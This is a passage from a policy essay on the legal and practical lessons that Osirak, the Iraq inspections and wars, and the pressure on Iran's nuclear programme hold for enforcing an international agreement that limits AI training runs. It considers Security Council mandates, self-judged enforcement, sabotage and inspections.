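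An agreement could make a Security Council mandate easier to get. Inspectors could give the Security Council evidence from inside the data center, and the agreement's ceiling on training would spare members an argument about how much is too much. Scher and colleagues suggest that their Executive Council could refer its recommendations to the UN, as the governing council of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. The United States and China would both have to approve such a recommendation, so two of the five permanent members with vetoes would probably not block it.

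The table below covers force only. Below that level, an agreement also gives A the option of countermeasures if B has signed.

| Arrangement | B's consent | Self-defence | Security Council authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral action | None, unless B invites A in | Only against an actual or, on the wider view, imminent armed attack | None |
| Self-judged enforcement | Disputed if B signed, and weaker if B objects at the time; none if B did not sign | The same test; breaking the agreement is not an armed attack | None |
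| Council-approved enforcement | Also disputed, but stronger if B agreed to accept the council's decisions; none if B did not sign | The same test, with the council's findings as evidence | None, unless the Security Council also approves |
| Security Council mandate | Not needed | Not needed | Enough by itself, within the terms of the resolution |

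## Iraq, 1981 to 2003: who decides that a breach justifies force

A Security Council mandate is the strongest legal basis A could have for disabling the hall. But governments have to agree that the mandate exists, and over Iraq they disagreed for years. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 on its own judgement. In 1991 a large coalition went to war with the Council's clear permission. In 1993, 1998 and 2003, smaller groups of states used force and argued that the earlier permission still covered them. Iraq had accepted limits on its weapons throughout this period, but those limits did not settle who could decide that it had broken them or what anyone could do about it.

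### Osirak, 1981

When Iraq signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1969, it agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities. In 1975 it arranged to buy a research reactor, Osirak, from France. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon (Reiter, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, 2005).

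Israel, which had not joined the NPT, tried covert sabotage first. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor cores before France could ship them, but the project went ahead. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of Osirak's two reactors in less than two minutes. The Israeli government argued that the reactor would start up within months, and that bombing it once it was running would scatter radioactive material over Baghdad. A could argue much the same about the hall.

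Judgments of how dangerous the Osirak reactor was depended on estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced, several of which Reiter collected. Even a very advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, so dividing that amount by each estimated production rate gives the time Osirak would have needed to produce enough for one bomb.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg |
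|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq's own programme | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The CIA thought Iraq could raise the output to about 10 kg by surrounding the core with uranium, but would find it hard to do this without the IAEA or the French noticing. The danger therefore depended heavily on how much Iraq could hide, which Reiter thinks was very little. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, with French technicians in the building every day. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied.

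Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who trusted the inspections much less. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian bombing raid, and a wartime blackout could make surveillance cameras useless. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. He probably has the stronger argument, but it might not have done much to reassure a government that expected its own destruction if he was wrong. Israel had not joined the NPT, so the treaty gave it no way to test its suspicion and did not require it to wait for anyone else to do so.

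Twelve days after the raid, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council noted that Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards and that, according to the IAEA, those safeguards had worked satisfactorily. It also called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. This makes sense, because a country has less reason to admit inspectors if an enemy can bomb it whatever they find.

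The Council considered Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. It imposed no penalty, and Israel neither paid Iraq nor opened its main reactor. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. This left open whether a similar raid after more diplomacy would have been acceptable.

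Opinion later shifted in Israel's favour. In 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reported that Israeli leaders credited the raid with keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam's hands. The American defence secretary thanked the pilots in person the following year. Farley, in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, writes that the strike eventually became "respectable". People thought better of the raid largely because they believed it had worked, although it was no more lawful in 1991 than in 1981.

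### Delay or acceleration

American officials doubted this early on. In August 1981 the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's nuclear research but might have increased its interest in the long run, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA called the raid a significant setback but did not think it had changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

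Reiter argues that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought one closer. Saddam rehabilitated his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. The programme became secret and grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice, which let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins. Meanwhile, Iraq worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand more.

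Jeremy Tamsett, whose opposing case Reiter discusses, notes that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He thinks the raid deserves much of the credit because it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved very difficult. Reiter answers that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. Iraq also had other unsolved problems, such as designing the explosives that set off a bomb, that would have delayed it with either material.

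Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that both sides were partly right. In her account, the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also pushed it onto a slower and harder technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was nevertheless on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. She described Iraq's efforts before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized", according to an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college.

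Reiter, by contrast, dates a direct order to build a bomb to December 1979. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people familiar with the programme considered unreliable, so Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more reliable on that point. Neither can show what Iraq would have done without the raid. Iraq was already at war with Iran, and Saddam might have expanded the programme for that reason alone.

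Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the country's nuclear program is. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a stronger motive to do so after the attack. If the same is true of AI, sabotage would work best against newcomers and worst against the countries with the strongest AI industries, unless those countries had trouble replacing their chips.

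### A mandate without an end date

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That November, in *Resolution 678* (1990), the UN Security Council authorized states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq met the Council's demands by 15 January 1991. Diplomats understand "all necessary means" to include military force. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. When the coalition attacked in January, hardly anyone disputed that it had a mandate.

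In the same sentence, the Council also permitted force to uphold "all subsequent relevant resolutions" and to restore peace and security in the area, and it set no end date for this permission. Cancelling it would therefore take a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto to keep the authorization in force.

After the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and let international inspectors check that it had done so. Iraq accepted. In the final paragraph, the Council undertook to take any further steps necessary, which suggests that it meant to keep such decisions for itself. But it did not expressly end the permission it had given in November 1990.

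The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. By UNSCOM's count, its inspectors destroyed or supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and 48 long-range missiles. In 1996 they demolished Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The IAEA dismantled the enrichment programme, which it had missed in the 1980s when it visited only the sites that Iraq declared. Inspectors did far better once they could go almost anywhere, so the challenge inspections in an AI agreement would matter a great deal.

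Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. In the summer of 1991 it also secretly destroyed many of its own weapons and kept few records, which later made it hard to prove that the weapons were gone. Four years later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed everything. At about the same time, Iraq admitted that it had lied about its biological weapons, so the inspectors had good reason to doubt him. B could face a similar problem if it stopped a secret training run, wiped the records, and then had to prove that the run was over.

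### Bombing while the Council was meeting

In January 1993 Iraq restricted the inspectors' flights. The president of the Security Council, speaking for its members, called this a material breach of Resolution 687 and warned of "serious consequences". In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other parties suspend or end a treaty. American, British and French aircraft then bombed targets in southern Iraq. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, said the raid had a mandate under Resolution 678. No later episode gave as much support to the idea that a serious breach could revive that resolution's permission to use force.

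In the autumn of 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether. The Council condemned this as a flagrant violation of Resolution 687 but did not authorize force. Faced with American and British threats, Iraq let the inspectors resume work. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, but the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency to do its work.

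The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, Operation Desert Fox, while the Council was still discussing the reports. Both governments argued that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms and that Resolution 678 therefore applied again. Russia and China replied that the Council had not authorized the bombing.

After the bombing, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM back in. Within weeks, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services, which gave Iraq a better excuse for keeping it out. No UN disarmament inspectors worked in the country for nearly four years. When the Council later deplored their absence, it blamed Iraq's refusal to cooperate and did not mention the bombing. Iraq had certainly obstructed the inspections, but the bombing meant to punish that obstruction ended them. From then on,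 foreign governments mostly had to guess what Iraq was doing.

### What the Council agreed in 2002

In September 2002 the Bush administration asked the Council for a resolution that would send inspectors back to Iraq and authorize force if Iraq did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. After about eight weeks of negotiation, all fifteen members voted on 8 November for *Resolution 1441* (2002), which provided for the inspections but did not authorize force.

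In it, the UN Security Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had thirty days to declare all its weapons programmes in full. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, including Saddam's palaces. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with any failure to cooperate, would be a "further material breach" and would be reported to the Council "for assessment". If the inspectors reported such a failure, the Council would meet at once "to consider the situation". The Council also recalled that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

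The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) records how the members then explained their votes. Nearly everyone agreed that the resolution contained no "automaticity", meaning that a further breach would not by itself permit war. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed but added that the resolution would not stop a member from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions if the Council failed to act decisively. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, expected the matter to return to the Council "for discussion", while France expected the Council to decide on a course of action. Mexico insisted that force needed the Council's prior and explicit approval, and Syria said it had voted in favour after assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for an attack.

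The meeting lasted less than an hour and a half. In that time, fifteen governments approved the same text and gave incompatible accounts of what it allowed. They probably could not have agreed unanimously on a clearer text.

### The revival argument

The governments that invaded Iraq in March 2003 argued that the permission to use force in Resolution 678, from 1990, had revived. They did not claim that Resolution 1441 authorized force on its own. In their view, Resolution 687 had only suspended the permission, and a material breach removed the basis for the suspension. In Resolution 1441 the Council found such a breach and offered Iraq one last chance to comply. The governments said Iraq had not taken that chance, so the permission was back in force. Opponents replied that the Council had made the ceasefire and only the Council could end it.

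| Words in the resolutions | Case for revival | Case that only the Council could decide |
|---|---|---|
| 678: "all subsequent relevant resolutions" | This includes 687 and its disarmament terms | The Council meant the resolutions on Kuwait that it had just listed |
| 687: a ceasefire if Iraq accepts the terms | The Council never cancelled the permission to use force, so a serious breach restores it | Iraq accepted, the war ended, and the Council reserved any further steps for itself |
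| 1441: "material breach" and "a final opportunity" | The Council had already found the breach | The Council postponed any consequences until it had seen how Iraq behaved |
| 1441: "to consider the situation" | The Council promised a discussion, not a decision | A discussion is pointless if states can go to war whatever comes of it |
| 1441: "serious consequences" | The Council used the same warning before the 1993 air raids | When the Council authorizes force, it uses "all necessary means" |

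The opponents had the stronger case. Supporters of revival had to be right on almost every point and explain why the United States had asked for an authorization in September if it already had one. Their argument still had some basis, because the 1993 precedent was real and the Council could have written "decide" instead of "consider".

The case for force also required someone to determine that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, addressed this question in confidential advice to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on 7 March 2003. He reported that the American government considered a breach an objective fact that any member state could assess for itself, and he knew of no other state that held this view. The British view was that the Security Council had to assess the breach, though he thought one could argue that it had done so in advance and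 now needed only to discuss the matter.

Goldsmith called this a "reasonable case" but was not confident that a court would accept it. He wrote that the safest course was to secure a further resolution. Without one, Britain would need hard evidence that Iraq was not complying, and the inspectors' views would carry great weight. He also rejected any right to use force against a danger that was not yet imminent, so Britain could not rely on self-defence.

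Goldsmith had thought in January that Britain needed another decision by the Council, and changed his mind partly after hearing from American and British negotiators. The Americans told him that France had privately understood it was voting to require only a discussion by the Council. He acknowledged that Britain had only the Americans' word for this. A government that had signed an AI agreement would be right to worry if its protection from attack could depend on two ambassadors' memories of a private conversation.

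### Who decided in the end

The United States, Britain and Spain did seek another resolution. In their draft, whose text CBS News published, the Council would have decided that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. The sponsors gave up on 17 March. President Jacques Chirac had announced that France would vote against the draft, and Blair's government blamed him for the failure. But the sponsors needed nine votes and could count on only their own three and Bulgaria's, so the draft would have failed even without a French veto.

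On the same day, three days before the invasion began, Goldsmith told Parliament in a short written answer that authority to use force existed. The answer omitted the doubts in his earlier advice. Before giving it, he had asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches, and Blair's office had replied that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view".

The most important judgement, that Iraq had wasted its last chance, therefore came from the head of the British government, which already had an army waiting in Kuwait. The Security Council had declined to make that judgement. Britain enforced the limit on its own assessment but claimed a Security Council mandate. Governments would at least not need that pretence under Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which openly allows one state to act on its own evidence.

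Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, told the BBC in September 2004 that the invasion did not conform to the Charter. When the interviewer pressed him, he said "it was illegal". In 2010 a Dutch committee led by Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Netherlands' Supreme Court, also concluded that the war had no adequate mandate. It rejected the Dutch government's position that Resolution 1441 allowed individual states to use force to make Iraq comply. This is fairly strong evidence of how independent lawyers read the resolution, because the government that appointed the committee had supported the invasion politically.

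The British inquiry under John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, did not rule on legality, but it called the way the government had decided it had a legal basis "far from satisfactory". It could not establish what evidence Blair had relied on when he confirmed the breach. It also found that Britain had undermined the Security Council's authority by acting without majority support there. No international court has decided whether the war was lawful.

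Better drafting could help an AI agreement avoid several of these disputes. Its parties could name the body that finds a breach, state how many votes a finding needs, and specify that discussing a breach does not by itself authorize action. They could also make every permission to use force expire after, say, thirty days unless the council renews it. States that wanted to keep using force would then have to win a vote, whereas after 1991 the states that wanted to stop it would have had to win one. But these rules would make it harder to get everyone to sign. Resolution 1441 was vague because Security Council members disagreed about force, and the governments negotiating an AI treaty would disagree at least as much.

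### A real breach without the weapons

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM, carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003. It found a small number of empty chemical warheads and some missiles that flew somewhat beyond the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq destroyed about seventy of those missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision. The inspectors found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq was making any.

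On 7 March, the day Goldsmith gave his advice, UNMOVIC head Hans Blix told the Council that Iraq had become more cooperative, but that its cooperation was not immediate. He still could not account for quantities of anthrax and nerve agent that Iraq had once made, and he expected the remaining work to take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that papers that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic.

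Supporters of the war were right that Iraq had broken Resolution 1441, because its declaration was incomplete and its cooperation came late. But a breach is weaker evidence of danger if governments that pose no threat also commit it, and Iraq had other reasons to behave as it did.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country after the invasion. Its final report in 2004, usually called the Duelfer Report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme and destroyed his undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The team found old munitions but no evidence that Iraq had resumed production. It thought Saddam wanted to rebuild his programmes once sanctions ended. In the meantime, he feared Iran and did not want it to know how weak he was.

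A state enforcing an AI agreement could make the same mistake. B might refuse to admit that its hall is half empty because it wants its neighbours to believe it has a powerful AI programme. It would then have broken the inspection rules, and A would have good reason to be suspicious, but the hall would contain nothing worth destroying.

### What debate failed to correct

Most governments on the Council wrongly believed at first that Iraq probably still had some prohibited weapons. The French and German intelligence services thought so too, although their governments opposed the invasion. The agencies were much less independent of one another than they appeared. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Germans passed his reports to the Americans, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the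 story to the Security Council as fact. Curveball later admitted that he had made it up. The Davids committee found that the Dutch services had very little information of their own about Iraq's weapons.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies from across the coalition would work together to find hidden chips. Pooling their information should help them find more, but if they had all interviewed the same engineer, a council that heard from every agency would still have only one source on the hall. Council approval protects against a false alarm only if some members have separate evidence, or at least know where the shared evidence came from.

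Inspections did much better than debate because they produced new facts. The American and British governments had made claims about Iraqi uranium purchases for months, but the IAEA exposed the Niger papers as forgeries soon after receiving them. UNMOVIC visited sites that Western intelligence services had recommended and found no prohibited stockpiles. The Chilcot inquiry criticized the British government for not reassessing its intelligence when the inspectors kept finding little.

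American and British officials could explain the empty sites by saying that Iraq was good at hiding things. Iraq's record in the 1980s gave them some reason to suspect this, but the suspicion meant that no ordinary inspection could clear Iraq. If A takes the same attitude towards B, inspections will not help much. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore decide in advance what would clear a suspect site, such as an inventory of its chips and an examination of what they had been computing.

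### Did the Council fail?

This history can be read as a success for the Council. It sent inspectors, heard their reports, and refused to approve a war over weapons that turned out not to exist. Earlier inspections had already removed most of what Iraq had kept. On this reading, the Council was right in 2003, and the fault lay with the two powerful members who ignored it rather than with collective authorization. Proposals to reform the system followed the war, but better procedures would not have helped if Washington was prepared to act without them.

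Much of this is right. Iraq was very nearly disarmed by 1998, more through inspections than air raids. A council member that doubted the evidence also refused to vote for war, which is what supporters of council approval hope a member will do in that position.

But many members refused without knowing that the weapons were gone. They thought Iraq might well have some and that inspectors should have more time to look. Their caution happened to match the facts, but the same caution could have led the Council to wrongly refuse force against a real and urgent danger.

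Inspections also depended partly on threats. Iraq readmitted the inspectors in 2002 while American forces were preparing for war, and Blix thought the military pressure had helped. Sanctions had limited what Iraq could buy for more than a decade, and ordinary Iraqis suffered terribly under them. The record is better evidence for inspections backed by some pressure than for inspections alone. Such pressure is also hard to control, because an army assembled in the desert to support inspectors cannot wait there indefinitely, and its government may come to see further inspections as a delay.

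The case of the hall also differs from Iraq in the time available. Blix needed months for his search, and Iraq was years from a nuclear weapon, so waiting would have added little risk. A ten-week training run is too short for a search of that length, but long enough for one visit to one building.

The Council's refusal had some effect. More than thirty countries joined the 1991 coalition, but in 2003 only Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops to invade alongside the Americans. Canada, normally a close military ally of the United States, stayed out because there was no new resolution. The United States could go ahead anyway because it hardly needed partners. A middle-sized country in A's position would need overflight rights, intelligence and diplomatic protection from others, so a refusal by the council would be much more likely to stop it.

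## Iran: UN sanctions, covert sabotage and airstrikes

The Security Council never authorized force against Iran, so governments had much less to argue about than over Iraq, where they disputed for years whether it had. From 2006 the Council tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme with sanctions. Some governments secretly sabotaged the programme, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed it.

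Iran therefore allows a direct comparison between authorized pressure and unauthorized sabotage. But the Council authorized only peaceful measures, and everyone who used force did so without its permission, so the episodes in Iran can't be used to settle State A's main question, which is whether disabling the hall would go better with a council's approval than without it. We can still see how each kind of pressure affected the programme and the inspectors who were trying to monitor it.

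### Six resolutions without force

The dispute was about uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5% and bombs need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was secretly building at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council passed six resolutions over the next four years.

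| Resolution | Date | Vote | What the Council added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | 14–1 | A demand that Iran suspend enrichment within a month |
| 1737 | December 2006 | 15–0 | A ban on supplying sensitive nuclear and missile technology; asset freezes |
| 1747 | March 2007 | 15–0 | A ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803 | March 2008 | 14–0, one abstention | Travel bans; a call for cargo inspections at ports and airports |
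| 1835 | September 2008 | 15–0 | No new sanctions |
| 1929 | June 2010 | 12–2, one abstention | A ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons; wider cargo inspections |

The Council made its first demand under Article 40 of the UN Charter and imposed the sanctions under Article 41, which excludes armed force. In the last resolution it also stressed that nothing in the text "compels" states to use or threaten force. That wording alone leaves open whether states were permitted to use force, but the Council was acting under Article 41 and so had not permitted it. Even to search an Iranian ship on the high seas, a navy needed the consent of the country whose flag the ship flew. The Council had also never authorized force against Iran before, so nobody could claim, as was claimed over Iraq, that an earlier authorization had revived.

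The sanctions cost Iran money and made parts harder to buy, but Iran kept enriching uranium. It had one working chain of 164 centrifuges in April 2006 and about 19,000 centrifuges installed by late 2013.

Going to the Council also reduced the inspectors' access. Since December 2003 Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the IAEA see more places and more information than ordinary inspections do. Iran stopped in February 2006, the month the board reported it to the Council, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Inspectors still visited the plants Iran had declared.

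The most painful sanctions went well beyond what the Security Council had ordered. In 2012 the United States began to penalize foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, and the European Union stopped buying the oil. If economic pressure brought Iran to negotiate, the Council had authorized only part of that pressure.

### The 2015 deal and the reversed veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and apply the Additional Protocol again. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb,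 up from two or three months.

The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Its seventh paragraph, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), said the earlier resolutions would end once the IAEA reported to the Council that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. If all went well, Resolution 2231 would itself end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption.

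Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators therefore agreed on a mechanism, known as snapback, that could restore the old sanctions without a vote to impose them. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Keeping the sanctions lifted therefore required nine votes and no veto, which is the threshold normally needed to impose sanctions.

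The deal guarded against cheating by Iran but not against American withdrawal. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from it and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) says that it lost track of Iran's centrifuge production as a result and will never be able to fill that gap in its knowledge.

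In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, mostly because the United States had left the deal and was no longer a participant in it. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in, and they triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

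Iran, Russia and China say the snapback was void because the three European governments had themselves broken the deal, by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift, and had skipped its dispute procedure. The Europeans answer that they started that procedure in January 2020. The text seems to support them, because it required only that a participant notify the Council of what it believed to be a serious breach, not that the Council agree. If the snapback was void, all the resolutions lapsed on 18 October 2025, and Russia and China act as though they did. The IAEA, at its board's request, still reports on whether Iran is obeying the original six resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment.

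An AI agreement could use this mechanism. Chip shipments to State B might stop thirty days after a complaint unless the parties voted to continue them, so B's allies could not use a veto to prevent the cutoff. But they could keep selling chips to B and say that the complaint was invalid.

### Stuxnet and what followed

While the Security Council was still adding sanctions, a computer worm called Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, and two years later David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has officially admitted this. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) called it the first computer network attack known to cause physical damage across international borders.

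Most of what outsiders know about the damage comes from IAEA inspectors, who kept counting centrifuges throughout. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those at the plant, in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet could be the cause, but this is an inference, since this type of centrifuge often broke without sabotage.

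Estimates of the delay differ even more. Sanger's sources in the Obama administration put it at eighteen months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), objected that Iran's enrichment capacity grew while the worm was supposedly damaging it. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed. Both accounts could be partly right if Iran would have expanded faster without Stuxnet, but nobody can measure how fast it would have expanded.

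Lindsay concluded that cyber weapons can marginally strengthen powerful states against weaker ones, and that because these weapons are complicated to build, attack is harder and defence easier than people tend to assume. Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), estimated that Stuxnet very probably cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. She added that both sides valued what was at stake about a hundred times more than they spent, so the expense is unlikely to have influenced either. Expense would matter even less to a government that thought a training run might kill everyone. The evidence for all these conclusions is thin, and Lindsay has since warned, in a talk the Hertie School announced as *Stuxnet revisited*, that secrecy makes this case especially hard to study.

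Iran did not expel the inspectors over Stuxnet, but it responded to later attacks, which it blamed on Israel, by restricting inspections and enriching uranium further. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, and within days Iran's parliament passed the law under which Iran abandoned the Additional Protocol. In April 2021 an explosion damaged centrifuges at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet. That June, saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran then kept the IAEA from replacing its cameras there for about six months, claiming that the attackers might have used the cameras.

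Iran had other grievances in those months, above all the American sanctions, and may have wanted an excuse for some of these steps. But sabotage gave it that excuse each time, and none of these operations stopped Iran for long.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement because since 2019 it had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June.

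This episode comes closest to self-judged enforcement of anything in the Iranian record. The IAEA's board had found a breach, on evidence from the agency's own inspectors, and two governments then decided by themselves how to respond. The comparison is imperfect because Israel has never joined the NPT and the board had found unexplained uranium, not a bomb. The board had also called on Iran to remedy the breach without asking anyone else to act. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting the breach to the Security Council would have required another resolution.

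According to the IAEA, the attacks affected an unfinished reactor and seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran had been running.

How far the strikes had set Iran back became a political dispute within days. President Trump said they had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had made an early estimate of only a few months. The director of the CIA responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. According to Reuters figures cited by the news agency JNS (2026), American intelligence estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months, and afterwards raised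 that estimate to nine to twelve months.

The CIA director's estimate was about buildings, while the Reuters figures concern how fast Iran could make a weapon if it tried, which depends largely on the material it still has. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, so enough for at least four bombs may have survived there. Iran would not need a plant as large as Natanz to enrich this material further.

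This may be why more bombing achieved so little. In May 2026, after two months of a second, much larger war, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported that the American estimate had not changed, although Israel had hit several more nuclear facilities.

On the other hand, Iran has not recovered as quickly as the lowest estimates implied it could. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The estimates covered only Iran's ability to recover, and it may have chosen not to rebuild while American and Israeli aircraft might return at any time. Grossi was also relying on satellite images, which would not reveal a small workshop in a tunnel.

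### What the inspectors lost

Inspectors had checked 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms before the strikes and have checked none of it since. The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, so by the end of July 2025 it had told Iran that a new check was overdue (IAEA, 2026).

The bombing itself stopped the inspections at first. The IAEA halted its work when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June, for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Just before the attacks, Iran had disclosed a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors in. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the attacks had prevented that visit, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. If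 B had agreed to open the hall and A bombed it the day before the visit, A might likewise never learn what was inside.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded an account of the uranium. The Iranian news site Tabnak also attributes Iran's withdrawal to the return of the UN sanctions, so authorized pressure probably contributed to the loss of cooperation too. Until then Iran had been cooperating a little. PBS reported that inspectors reached nearly all the undamaged sites at least once between June 2025 and February 2026.

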